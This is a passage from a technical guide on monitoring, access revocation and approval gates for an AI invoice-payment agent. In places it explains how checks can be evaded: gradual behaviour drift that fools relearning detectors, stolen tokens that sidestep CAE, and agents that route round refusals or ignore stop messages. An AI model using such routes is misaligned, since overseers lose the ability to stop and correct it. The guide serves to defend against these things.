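A new agent has no history to compare its behaviour with. The company can borrow a baseline from similar agents, such as others created from the same blueprint, but a flaw they all share will then look normal. Collecting enough good sessions from the new agent itself can take a long time. To set a threshold that only one good session in 1,000 exceeds, the company needs well over 1,000 good sessions. If the clerk uses the invoice agent five times a day, that takes most of a working year.

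The baseline also has to come from successful sessions. In the airline and retail tests, only one of the model families that Naagarajan and Streif tried succeeded often enough to provide one. With an earlier set of 21 successes, they could not tell whether activations or the text of the conversation worked better. The invoice agent's baseline could use only sessions whose payments the accounts team has since matched to real orders. Until there are enough of these sessions, security depends on the gateway's rules and the bank's limits.

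A legitimate change to an agent or its tools can make an old baseline useless. A new model may look up each supplier twice, or a new accounting system may change the order of the steps. A detector can also lose accuracy because of a change outside the agent. When a different model played the customers in Naagarajan and Streif's tests, the score of a detector based on the conversation's text fell from 0.805 to 0.547, close to chance. The detector based on activations did not get worse (0.781 before, 0.810 after).

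The company should therefore start a new baseline when it changes the agent's model, tools or tasks, using the version number in the agent's records. It should do this only for approved changes. If the software relearns automatically whenever behaviour shifts, an attacker who alters the agent's instructions can cause a shift and have the new behaviour accepted as normal.

An attacker can exploit automatic relearning by changing an agent's behaviour gradually. Suppose the invoice agent reads 20 supplier records a day, and the software raises an alert if the number is more than 20% above the previous week's average. An attacker who increases the number by 10% a week never triggers the alert. After 26 weeks, the agent reads 20 × 1.1²⁶ ≈ 238 records a day, and the software treats that as normal. Also comparing the number with a fixed reference period, such as the agent's first approved month,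 would expose the increase. A cap of 50 records a day would stop the increase in the tenth week.

### Harm that looks normal

Some harmful actions don't depart from any baseline. *Detecting Shadow AI* demonstrates this problem by comparing an agent with an ordinary program that ran the same script and made the same pattern of connections, but to a different remote service. A detector that ignored the service had to flag both or neither. The study's detector identified the agent because it also checked the service's address.

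Naagarajan and Streif's detector also did worst on runs with few outward signs of trouble. Its score fell to 0.624 when they excluded every run in which a tool had returned an error. On the Uber benchmark, ADR did worst on permission abuse, catching one of five attacks, though five cases are too few for a reliable rate.

A longer history of an agent's behaviour would only make its payment of a forged invoice from a registered supplier look more ordinary. Catching the forgery requires checking the invoice against a fact from outside the agent's behaviour, such as whether the company ordered the goods.

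## Withdrawing access while an agent is working

An alert alone doesn't stop an agent. If detection software reports at 9:10 that the invoice agent is opening personnel emails, an administrator can disable the agent at once. But the company's mail service may still accept the agent's one-hour token, issued at 9:00, until 10:00, as in the earlier example of the suspended clerk. To end access before the token expires, the company has to revoke it.

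The delay occurs because the mail service does not contact Entra when it checks the agent's access token. It checks only the permissions, expiry time and Entra signature contained in the token, so it cannot detect that the administrator has disabled the agent. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), from the German security company ERNW, reports that the delay can last up to 90 minutes. It remains even if the administrator also revokes the account's refresh tokens, the longer-lived credentials that programs exchange for new access tokens.

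An identity service could issue shorter-lived tokens. Microsoft tried this and found that it made applications less reliable without removing the risk. The mail service could also check the token with the identity service on every call. OAuth has a standard for this, but Entra doesn't support it because Microsoft thinks it would add too much traffic. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes the added delay as acceptable in most cases. Both views are reasonable, since Entra handles requests from a huge number of programs and a company's own gateway handles only a few agents.

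The third option is for the identity service to send a message when something changes. Microsoft chose this approach, and the OpenID standards described below are also based on it.

### From an alert to stopped work

For the agent that is opening personnel emails, a withdrawal by message has six steps:

1. **Signal.** Detection software raises the agent's risk rating.
2. **Decision.** An analyst or an automatic rule decides to withdraw access.
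3. **Message.** The identity service sends a notice to each system that accepts the agent's tokens.
4. **Receipt.** Each system verifies the notice and records that the agent's session is no longer valid.
5. **Refusal.** The agent makes another call, and the system rejects the token although it has not expired.
6. **Stopped work.** The harness stops the agent, and the company deals with anything the agent has already started.

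The first two steps can take the longest. Some of Entra's risk detections take up to two days to appear, as described earlier, and sending messages faster can't make up for that delay.

At step 5, the harness should end the run when a system rejects a token because of a revocation. If it instead passes the refusal to the model as an ordinary error, the agent may look for a way round it. The PocketOS agent responded to a credential problem by finding another credential, and Jha and colleagues found that agents often react badly to access errors.

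A company may also think a withdrawal is complete when it isn't. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) considers an agent whose permissions are stored at eight tool gateways, some of which may not get the notice. If each gateway independently receives it in time with a probability of 99%, the chance that at least one doesn't is

1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 7.7%

A gateway may confirm that it received the withdrawal notice before it starts refusing calls. A more reliable check is to send every gateway a harmless test call using the withdrawn session and confirm that each one rejects it. The company can also set each gateway to discard its stored permissions if it loses contact with the identity service for more than, say, a minute.

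### The Shared Signals Framework and CAEP

The Shared Signals Framework is a standard for exchanging security messages between systems. One system, the transmitter, sends events to another, the receiver, over a connection called a stream. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Shared Signals Working Group*, the transmitter can push events as they occur, or the receiver can collect them. If the receiver collects them once a minute, an event may wait up to a minute before it has any effect.

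The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines types of event for this framework. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved both as final specifications in September 2025. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, define eight event types, three of which are especially useful for agents:

- **Session revoked** means that a session is no longer valid.
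- **Token claims change** means that a fact stated in a token has changed, and gives the new value. If the invoice agent's role changes from "payer" to "reader", the gateway can refuse payments and still let it read invoices.
- **Risk level change** gives a new rating of low, medium or high for a user, device, session or other subject.

In simplified form, an event about the invoice agent could contain:

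```
sender:         the company's identity service
receiver:       the payment gateway
subject:        invoice agent, session 58
event:          session revoked
time of event:  09:12:03
time issued:    09:12:05
reason:         opened mail unrelated to invoices
```

The sender signs the event so that the receiver can verify where it came from. Without a signature, an attacker could shut down a company's agents by sending false notices. The receiver chooses how to respond, so a product can accept a "session revoked" event and only log it. A buyer should ask what the product does after it receives one.

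CAEP also doesn't evaluate the agent's actions. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, notes that CAEP governs how long a token stays valid but not which actions the token properly authorises. If no system has detected that a payment is fraudulent, there is no event to send.

### The interoperability profile and work on agents

Two products can both support CAEP and still fail to work together, for instance because they identify users differently. The OpenID Foundation is preparing an interoperability profile that sets minimum requirements. The July 2026 draft, *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026), requires signed events and describes three uses: session revocation, credential changes and changes in a device's compliance with company rules. They don't include changes in token claims or risk level. A product has to support only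 one of the three, so it could conform by reporting that a laptop lacks a security update, without supporting session revocation.

The CAEP Interoperability Profile was not yet final in early December 2026. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026), a public review began in July, but on 15 September the working group decided to revise the draft and restart the process. The new reviews last 15 and 60 days and are usually followed by a 14-day vote, so the profile could not become final before mid-December.

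Work on agents is at an earlier stage. CAEP covers "human or robotic users", so a sender can already name an agent as the subject, but none of the event types is specific to agents. Tulshibagwale (2025, *Call notes*) describes a working-group discussion of how to revoke an agent's session and what harm revoking it might do. One participant thought agents might need new events. Another wanted records to identify the person an agent was working for. If the company suspends the clerk, for example, a receiver has to know which agent sessions depend on the clerk's authority.

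The OpenID Foundation has a group on AI identity, but the group leaves the writing of protocols to other working groups, according to the foundation's *Artificial Intelligence Identity Management Community Group* page. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) cites a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. The draft describes reducing an agent's access or re-evaluating policy after a change signal, but no product has to follow it.

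### Microsoft's continuous access evaluation

Microsoft's version, continuous access evaluation (CAE), is based on CAEP and has been generally available since January 2022. For users, Microsoft lists five events that can end access early:

- An administrator deletes or disables the account.
- Somebody changes or resets the password.
- An administrator turns on multifactor authentication for the user.
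- An administrator revokes all the user's refresh tokens.
- Entra ID Protection rates the user as high risk.

Microsoft aims to respond in near real time but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes. Rules about network addresses take effect immediately because the resource, such as the mail service, can check the address itself. Other policy changes and changes to group membership can take up to a day. An administrator who removes an agent's user from a group in an emergency therefore also needs to revoke the user's sessions.

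CAE works only if both the resource and the client (the program requesting access) support it. The resource rejects the token with a special response, and the client then requests a new one from Entra. A client that doesn't support CAE gets an ordinary token, valid for an hour by default, and Entra re-evaluates access only when the client renews it. If the resource doesn't support CAE, it accepts the token until it expires. Clients that support CAE can receive tokens that last up to 28 hours, on the reasoning that events will end access when necessary.

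ERNW found that only 33 (4.5%) of the 740 Microsoft resources whose tokens it could inspect supported CAE. They included the main Microsoft 365 services and Azure DevOps, but not Azure Key Vault, where companies keep passwords and keys. Only seven of the 33 issued the longer tokens. Microsoft is still extending coverage, and Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) reports that the company announced support in Power Platform in August 2026.

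ERNW also found that the client decides whether to request a token that CAE can revoke, and some of Microsoft's own programs didn't request one. Someone who steals a refresh token can request an ordinary access token and avoid CAE, unless the company has bound refresh tokens to particular devices.

ERNW then triggered the events and repeated a request every ten seconds until the resource refused it. SharePoint and Teams usually refused within 10–40 seconds, while Exchange Online often took up to five minutes. Network address changes took effect immediately in every test. These times are rough because ERNW measured each case only three times, but all are well below 15 minutes.

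### Whether it covers agents

Microsoft's documentation doesn't make clear whether CAE covers agent identities. *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* describes a version for software that works only for requests to Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach Microsoft 365 data. This version responds when an administrator disables or deletes the program's identity, or when ID Protection rates it as high risk. Developers have to opt in. The page lists companies' own applications as supported and excludes managed identities, whose credentials Azure handles, but it doesn't mention agents.

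Microsoft's page on Conditional Access for agents mentions continuous access evaluation (CAE) once, as an event that can lead to a new policy evaluation. It doesn't say that a resource will then refuse an agent's existing token. Agent sign-ins appear in the same log as those of other software identities, so CAE may well cover agents too, but a company shouldn't rely on this without testing it. To do so, the company can have a test agent call Microsoft Graph every ten seconds, disable the agent, and time the first refusal.

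Even if CAE does cover agents, its fastest feature relies on location conditions, which Microsoft says don't apply to agents acting under their own identities. Session controls don't apply to them either, which rules out ERNW's remedy for 28-hour tokens, a session control that limits them to the normal lifetime.

With delegated access, the token belongs to the clerk, so the five user events should apply if the agent's software requests the right kind of token. But none of these events concerns the agent, so the company might have to end the clerk's sessions to stop it, which would interrupt the clerk's other work.

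Neither the bank nor the company's own payment gateway is part of this system. ERNW found no public interface through which other companies' resources can receive CAE events. A company can get indirect protection by sending traffic through Microsoft's Global Secure Access service. Otherwise it has to build its own way to stop payments.

### How many calls a delay allows

The number of calls an agent can make before its access ends is the delay divided by the time between calls. At one call every two seconds, an agent whose token has 50 minutes left can make 50 × 60 / 2 = 1,500 calls.

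| How access ends | Delay | Further calls |
|---|---|---|
| A 28-hour token expires, with no revocation | 28 hours | 50,400 |
| An ordinary token expires | 50 minutes | 1,500 |
| CAE, at the delay Microsoft warns of | 15 minutes | 450 |
| CAE, at Exchange Online's slower times in ERNW's tests | 5 minutes | 150 |
| CAE, at the usual times for SharePoint and Teams | 10–40 seconds | 5–20 |
| The gateway checks a list of withdrawn sessions before every call | Almost none | The call in progress, at most |

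A check at the gateway is much faster because the administrator's decision goes straight to the component that blocks calls. If looking up the list takes 20 milliseconds, it adds 1% to a two-second step. A thief with a copied token can bypass the gateway, and then only the mail service's slower response can stop the thief.

Withdrawing access quickly matters much more for reading than for payments. Two payments of €5,000 use up the invoice agent's daily allowance in about four seconds, so even the fastest CAE response would come too late, and only the allowance limits the loss. Reading may have no such limit, and an agent that opens one email per call could read 450 in 15 minutes. A cap on emails per session would reduce that number.

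### Choosing how much to withdraw

A wider response stops more of an attack but does more damage if the alarm is false.

| Response | What it stops | What can continue | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse one call | That call | Every other call, including another attempt | The clerk makes one payment by hand |
| Narrow permissions | One kind of action, such as payments | Reading mail | Bills wait |
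| Pause the agent | Its next steps | Submitted jobs; use of a stolen token | A delay, after which the agent can resume |
| End the session | Use of that session's tokens, once each system has the notice | Other sessions, and new ones if nothing blocks them | A task stops halfway |
| Disable the identity | New tokens for every session | Existing tokens, until they expire or the company revokes them | Everyone loses the agent |

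The right choice depends on the evidence. If an agent attempts a single payment to an unregistered account, the company should refuse it. If the agent has read planted instructions, it may respond to a refusal by trying something else, so the company should pause it and have someone read the session. The pause control must be in the harness or gateway, because an agent may carry on after a message telling it to stop, as Summer Yue's agent did.

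Pausing an agent doesn't stop someone who has stolen its token, because the thief doesn't use the company's harness. The company has to end the session, replace the credentials and block new sign-ins. Graslie stresses in *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous* that blocking new tokens and revoking existing ones are separate actions. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) describes how an administrator can mark an application as compromised, which makes Entra revoke its access. A separate Conditional Access policy has to stop the application from signing in again. Otherwise, an agent that acts under its own identity could get a new token within seconds, with no person involved.

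Wide responses can also leave work half finished. SailPoint's *Continuous Access Evaluation*, the manual for a product that links identity systems, warns that long-running operations fail if an administrator disables the product's identity while they are running. The invoice agent may pay a bill but not mark it as paid, as with a failed checker, and somebody then has to finish the record. Restoring access also takes time. Microsoft says that when an administrator re-enables a user, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise the change and Exchange Online takes 35–40.

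### Work that continues after access ends

Revoking a token prevents future calls that need it, but Zhou and Zhang point out that the effect on other work depends on how far that work has progressed. If the agent has scheduled a payment for tomorrow, the bank already holds the order and may carry it out without checking the token again. The company has to cancel the order, but it can't use the agent's credentials because it has just revoked them, so the accounts team needs its own access to the bank's cancellation function.

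If a payment times out just before the company withdraws the agent's access, the agent can't retry it, but the bank may already have made the payment. Zhou and Zhang recommend checking with the service whether the payment went through and treating the amount as possibly spent until the service confirms either way, so it should count against the daily allowance in the meantime.

Agents can also pass tasks to other agents, which may keep working after the first one stops. *VERA* (2026) proposes a rule for who should lose access when a company withdraws one delegation. An agent keeps its access if another valid chain of delegation still leads to it. If G is the network of delegations and e is the one the company withdraws, the agents that lose access are

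reach(G) ∖ reach(G ∖ {e})

Here reach(G) is the set of agents with at least one valid chain. Suppose the clerk delegates to the invoice agent, which uses a supplier-lookup agent and a currency agent. The finance manager's reporting agent also uses the lookup agent. If the company withdraws the clerk's delegation, the invoice and currency agents lose access, while the lookup agent keeps it for the manager's report. Cutting off every agent below the clerk would break that report, and if a supplier runs the currency agent, the company could miss it by cutting off only the agents it runs itself.

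The lookup agent still has to drop any request that came from the invoice agent. Each delegated request should therefore carry the ID of the original session, so that the lookup agent can cancel the invoice agent's requests without stopping the manager's.

Revoking an agent's access to data doesn't affect copies it has already made. If the agent saved personnel emails to a shared folder, the company has to use the session's log to find the copies and delete them, or restrict who can open the folder. If the agent emailed them to an outsider, the company can only ask the recipient to delete them.

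## Cases that automatic checks cannot decide

A gateway decides whether to allow a call based on what the agent has done so far and what it proposes to do next. Some rules a company might want can't be enforced with that information, however good the software is. Even when the information is enough, the software may have to interpret an email or infer what the clerk meant.

### What a monitor can enforce

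*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analyses monitors that observe one run of a program step by step and halt it before a step that would break a rule. It proves that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules of the form "this bad thing never happens". One example is a rule that forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and halts the program if it tries to send a message in the second state.

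The proof starts from what the monitor can't know. It can't see what the program would have done in other circumstances, so it has to judge each run separately. It also can't see the future, so it must stop a run that has broken the rule even if later steps would have put things right. If τ is the run so far and σ is any continuation, an enforceable rule P therefore has to satisfy

P(τ) is false ⇒ P(τσ) is false

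The monitor must also be able to reject every bad run after a finite number of steps. A gateway that refuses a call and lets the agent try something else has the same limit. Schneider found that notifying the program instead of halting it doesn't make any more rules enforceable.

Many of the invoice agent's rules are safety properties. For example, any violation of "never pay an unregistered account" or "never pay an invoice twice" occurs at one identifiable call.

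A gateway that checks an agent's emails cannot always determine whether a reply reveals a secret, because that depends on what the agent would have written in other circumstances. Suppose a company wants to hide that it is short of cash, and a supplier asks its agent when it will be paid. The agent answers "Friday". The reply reveals nothing if the agent would have answered "Friday" anyway, but if it would have answered "today" with more money in the bank, the supplier may be able to infer the shortage. The email is the same in both cases. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a general theory of rules like this one, which concern a whole set of possible runs, and *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys ways to check them, which require comparing several runs. The company could test the agent twice with different bank balances, but a gateway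 in front of a live agent has only one run to check.

Schneider notes that monitors protect secrets in practice by enforcing a stricter rule that guarantees secrecy. For example, a system based on data labels could forbid any email to a supplier once the agent has read the bank balance. That rule would also block the harmless reply, which helps explain why such systems prevent so much useful work.

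The monitor also can't ensure that the agent completes its task. An invoice still unpaid at noon doesn't break the rule "every valid invoice gets paid", because the agent could pay it later. The monitor therefore never detects a violation, and halting the agent would only make payment less likely. If the rule had a deadline, the monitor could detect a missed payment but couldn't prevent it. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge this gap in Sapien. If planted text persuades the agent to stop working, the agent makes no forbidden call and Sapien does nothing. The company needs a separate report of overdue invoices.

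In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) studied monitors that can also suppress a program's actions or insert their own, and proved that these monitors can enforce some rules about completion. For example, to enforce the rule "every payment has an entry in the books", a gateway could hold a payment until the agent submits the entry, then release both. If the agent stopped before submitting the entry, the payment would not take effect, which would prevent many of the half-finished payments described earlier.

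These monitors still observe only one run at a time, so they cannot enforce secrecy. They can insert only actions they can compute, so a gateway could write a bookkeeping entry but couldn't write a good answer to a supplier's complaint.

### Attacks that Sapien's policies admitted

Schneider's monitor also needs a test that a computer can run at each step. "Never send a false summary" is a safety property, but ordinary code can't reliably recognise a false summary. Most of the attacks that Sapien's policies admitted exploited this weakness. The policies admitted a small minority of attacks on AgentDojo and about a third on the full Toolathlon set, and the percentages below are shares of those admitted attacks.

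| Cause | AgentDojo | Toolathlon | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of content | 82.1% | 84% | An agent that compiles interview feedback changes a rejection to "strong hire" |
| Imprecise policy | 1.8% | 16% | The policy specifies a folder but not a file, so the agent can alter other files there |
| Unrestricted reading | 16.1% | None reported | The policy lets the agent open any web page, including one the attacker chose |

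In the interview example, the agent has permission to write the summary and writes it to the correct file, so only the text itself is wrong. Sapien either leaves such text unchecked or relies on a judge model, which the test treated as already fooled. This category also includes requests to take instructions from an untrusted document, such as "follow the instructions in this notice".

The 82.1% overstates the danger somewhat. One goal, making the agent output a certain sentence, accounts for 36% of the attacks admitted on AgentDojo. An agent can do this in its final reply without calling a tool, so no policy on tool calls could stop it. The equivalent for the invoice agent would be a mailbox summary that leaves out a supplier's complaint, which could mislead the clerk but wouldn't move any money.

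Better policy writing could fix the imprecise policies. One AgentDojo policy specified which scheduled payment the agent could edit but did not restrict the new recipient. Another had a misspelled parameter name, so the real parameter had no restriction. Software could catch the second mistake by comparing the policy with the tool's definition. For a few payment tools, a company could have a person write and check the policy templates.

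The unrestricted reading was partly deliberate. Sapien often leaves reading tools unrestricted so that the agent can explore, because a strict limit would block tasks that need a page nobody anticipated. The company can set tighter limits for an agent whose tasks vary less, such as the invoice agent, which has little reason to open web pages.

### Requests with several readings

When a request has several reasonable meanings, Sapien permits all of them. If the clerk writes "reply to Bob" and the inbox has emails from two Bobs, the agent may reply to either, and one of them could be an attacker. Anthropic gives a similar example, adapted from its internal incident log. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

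Asking the user is the practical solution, but the system often can't do this at the start, because the policy writer hasn't seen the inbox. Ordinary code can detect an ambiguous request later by counting the results of a lookup. If "pay Acme" matches two open orders, the gateway can stop and let the clerk choose. The choices should come from the company's order records, because an attacker could add a plausible choice to any list based on emails.

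Counting matches doesn't help with a request such as "clean up the mailbox", because the clerk may not have decided what "clean up" means. The agent can instead propose a list of changes, and the mail tool can block them until the clerk approves the list. This works for 20 emails, but few people would read a list of 2,000 carefully.

### Tools that can do almost anything

A rule can check the amount and recipient in the arguments of a payment call, but it can't generally determine what a program sent to a code interpreter will do. Tiffany and colleagues removed the general Python tool from their Toolathlon tests, although a few tasks would have used it, and made Sapien restrict which shell commands an agent could run. Their results therefore don't apply to an agent that can run arbitrary code.

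People can't easily judge such calls either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't show what the command would do to the user's files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

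Users also give broad permissions in advance. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a permission prompt. Many of these rules covered any Python or Node program, which in practice is almost the same as allowing everything. Claude Code ignores such rules while its judge model is deciding which actions to allow.

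The company can split a general tool into narrow ones. The invoice agent could have a tool that takes only an order number, while code fills in the account and the amount. Somebody has to build and maintain each narrow tool and remove the general one. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages works only if it covers every way of sending them, including obscure ones.

Some work needs code, such as reconciling a supplier's unusual spreadsheet. The company can run that code in an isolated environment that contains only a copy of the spreadsheet and has no network connection or credentials, so the code can't pay anyone or leak anything. Its answer may still be wrong, so the gateway should treat it as untrusted.

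### Users who misuse their authority

A clerk might ask the agent to pay a friend's company, which is a registered supplier, for work that nobody did. The request is clear and the account number is correct. Sapien doesn't check whether the request is honest, and any system that compares actions with requests will find that this payment matches.

Asking the clerk to approve the payment would achieve nothing. Zhou and Zhang define an approval as a confirmation from the user or a designated reviewer. Here the company needs a reviewer who doesn't report to the clerk and can check whether the work was done. This protection fails if the two collude or if the reviewer trusts the clerk without checking.

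The company can also withhold a task from the agent. Claude Code has rules that its judge may not override at the user's request, such as one against sending secrets outside the company. A user who still wants to do this has to change modes or run the command personally. Such rules don't restrict what people do without the agent. The invoice agent should have no tool for registering suppliers, so that a clerk who wants to add a supplier has to follow the usual procedure, including its checks.

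### How people respond to approval requests

Several of these answers depend on a person reading a request and thinking about it. Studies from 2026 suggest that people do this less well as requests become routine.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most prompts concern harmless commands. The study with paid testers described earlier is better evidence of carelessness, because testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. However, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, so they evidently read some requests, though they may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

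Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for the same effect in real work. They studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten code changes written by agents. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79. The changes didn't get smaller, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. But the agents may have improved during the seven months studied, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. They recommend rotating reviewers and having a second person check long runs of approvals.

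A company could try to reduce prompts by letting people set rules in advance. Yan (2026) tested this approach with 113 people from outside the software industry in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* Each person supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task.

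| Who decided | Participants | Prompts per person | Excess actions blocked | Excess actions approved when prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| A model, which passed some actions to the participant | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| The participant's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

In the last group, participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Getting fewer prompts did not make them more careful, and they approved two thirds of the excess actions they were asked about.

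The result is tentative. Yan recruited extra people for the last group after random assignment had ended, and the difference between that group and the model-reviewed group was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants also had no money at stake. Still, the result suggests that a company should set its "never" rules itself, since participants chose "never" only 16 times.

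### What an approval screen must show

The design of the screen can make a large difference. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Planted text leads the agent to put the individual invoice entries in a file called report.csv. When the agent later asks for permission to send the auditor this file, nothing in the request looks wrong.

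The researchers gave 80 volunteers one of four screens. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
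| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts, and the benefit of rearranging them is uncertain. After adjustment, the last screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. An accounts clerk would see far fewer unsafe requests than these volunteers did and might pay less attention. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

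For the invoice agent, a screen based on this work could look like this:

```
Your request:      "Pay this morning's invoices"
Proposed payment:  €4,600 to Norden Print, account ending 5127
Consequence:       pays an invoice with no matching order
                   into an account registered 6 days ago
Account source:    supplier register (open the change record)
Amount source:     email from outside the company (open the email)
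Not verified:      whether Norden Print asked for the account change
Can you undo it?   Probably not after today
Choices:           pay / refuse this payment /
                   refuse all payments to this supplier today
```

The first lines follow Hossain and colleagues' principles of showing the user's own words, the exact action and its combined consequence. They also want each claim linked to its evidence and any gaps made visible. The last two lines follow *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. It recommends making clear whether the user can undo an action, and letting the user reject either one action or the whole approach. It also warns against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because they may only reflect fatigue.

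The gateway should fill in the screen from its own records, not from the agent's description. An approval should cover only the payment on the screen, so the gateway has to ask again if the amount or account changes afterwards. Zhou and Zhang point out that an approval can also go out of date while an action waits in a queue, so it should expire.

### When to ask

Approvals become worthless if a gateway sends every payment to a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. The gate sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them.

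The company should also consider how certain the gateway is. Hossain and colleagues' monitor returns "unknown" when its records are incomplete. In a test with some records missing, blocking every unknown case reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 76.7%. The researchers suggest sending these cases to a person, with a statement of what is missing.

For the invoice agent, the gateway could first refuse any payment that breaks a fixed rule, whoever requested it. For the others, it would ask a person if

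d × p × u × a > c

Here a is the amount, u is the share the company couldn't recover, p is the chance that the payment is wrong, d is the share of wrong payments an approver would catch, and c is the cost of asking. The left side is the average loss that asking would prevent. The table assumes that an approver catches half of the wrong payments and that asking costs €3 of working time.

| Payment | Chance it is wrong | Share not recoverable | Loss prevented by asking | Decision |
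|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1,850 to Acme's registered account, matching an open order | 0.01% | 20% | €0.02 | Pay |
| €4,600 to Norden Print, with a new account and no matching order | 5% | 90% | €103.50 | Ask |
| €3,900 to an account that appears only in an email | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Refuse |

The probabilities are invented, but the decision about Norden Print doesn't depend on their exact values. Asking an approver is worthwhile if more than about one such payment in 690 is wrong. Even if the approver was tired and caught only 5% of wrong payments, asking would prevent an average loss of €10.35.

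The rule understates the cost of asking about small risks. Each unnecessary request may make the approver less attentive to the next one, so the company should set c above €3.

The third payment could also be referred to a person for review, but a busy clerk might approve it. Refusing it does little harm, because the supplier can register the account through the ordinary procedure and be paid a few days later.

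For Norden Print, the approver needs information that the gateway doesn't have. The best way to get it is to phone the supplier on a number the company had on file before the account changed. If the agent runs at night, the payment can wait until someone is available to make the call.

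## Testing whether the system works

The invoice agent's rules, alert thresholds and approval requests depend on estimates, such as a 5% chance that a payment to a new account is wrong. A trial lets the company replace some of these estimates with measurements before it relies on the checks.

### A trial in five steps

1. The company lists the agent's ordinary tasks and the losses it most wants to avoid. For the invoice agent, the losses might be a payment to a fraudster, a second payment of the same bill, and a leak of one supplier's prices to another.
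2. It runs the tasks, and staged attempts to cause each loss, with only the fixed permissions in place. The staged attempts use a copy of the company's systems with invented data and no real money.
3. It turns on the new checks in monitoring mode, so that they record a verdict on each live call but block nothing.
4. The accounts team reviews the calls on which the checks disagreed with what actually happened.
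5. The company turns on blocking in stages, starting with the rules that rarely object to honest work.

The baseline in step 2 includes the fixed permissions because the company wants to know what the new checks add. If the bank's daily allowance already stops a staged theft, testers should not credit the gateway with stopping it. *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), a draft from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), recommends confirming that each harmless task succeeds and each staged attack causes the intended harm with the product off. Testers should ideally repeat this after the trial, because a model or tool update, rather than the product, can disable an attack.

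Suppose the checks run in monitoring mode for 30 working days. The agent makes 360 payments in that time, and the checks would have refused 14 of them. The accounts team examines these 14 and a random sample of the others, without knowing which ones the checks would have refused. The team finds that two of the 14 were duplicate payments and 12 were legitimate. If all the other payments were legitimate too, the checks would have refused 12 of 358 legitimate payments, or 3.4%. In nine of the 12 cases, a delivery charge had taken the bill above the order value, so the company decides to let bills exceed it by a small margin. It then has to test the new rule on later payments, because it wrote the rule to fit these.

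Monitoring gives a good estimate of false refusals because honest payments are plentiful. Fraud is rare, so 360 ordinary payments may include no attacks. Only the staged attempts can show what the checks miss. Monitoring also can't show how the agent would respond to a refusal. Agents recovered from most of Sapien's refusals on Toolathlon but from fewer than a third on AgentDojo. The company therefore has to count lost tasks with blocking turned on, first in the copy and then with one clerk.

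In the first live stage, the gateway could refuse payments to unregistered accounts, which doesn't require a language model. The next stage could add policies written for each request, and the last could add a judge model's verdicts. The company should decide in advance what would make it go back a stage, such as the gateway refusing more than two legitimate payments in a week.

### What to measure

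| Measure | How to calculate it | A common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions stopped | Harmful calls blocked before they take effect, as a share of those that reach the check | Counting attacks that the model ignored |
| Legitimate tasks lost | Tasks that succeed in the baseline but fail with blocking on | Counting refused calls, although the agent may recover |
| False alarms | Harmless calls or sessions flagged, as a share of all harmless ones | Using only test tasks that look obviously harmless |
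| Delay | Added time for each type of call, including the slowest ones | Giving one average for reading mail and making payments |
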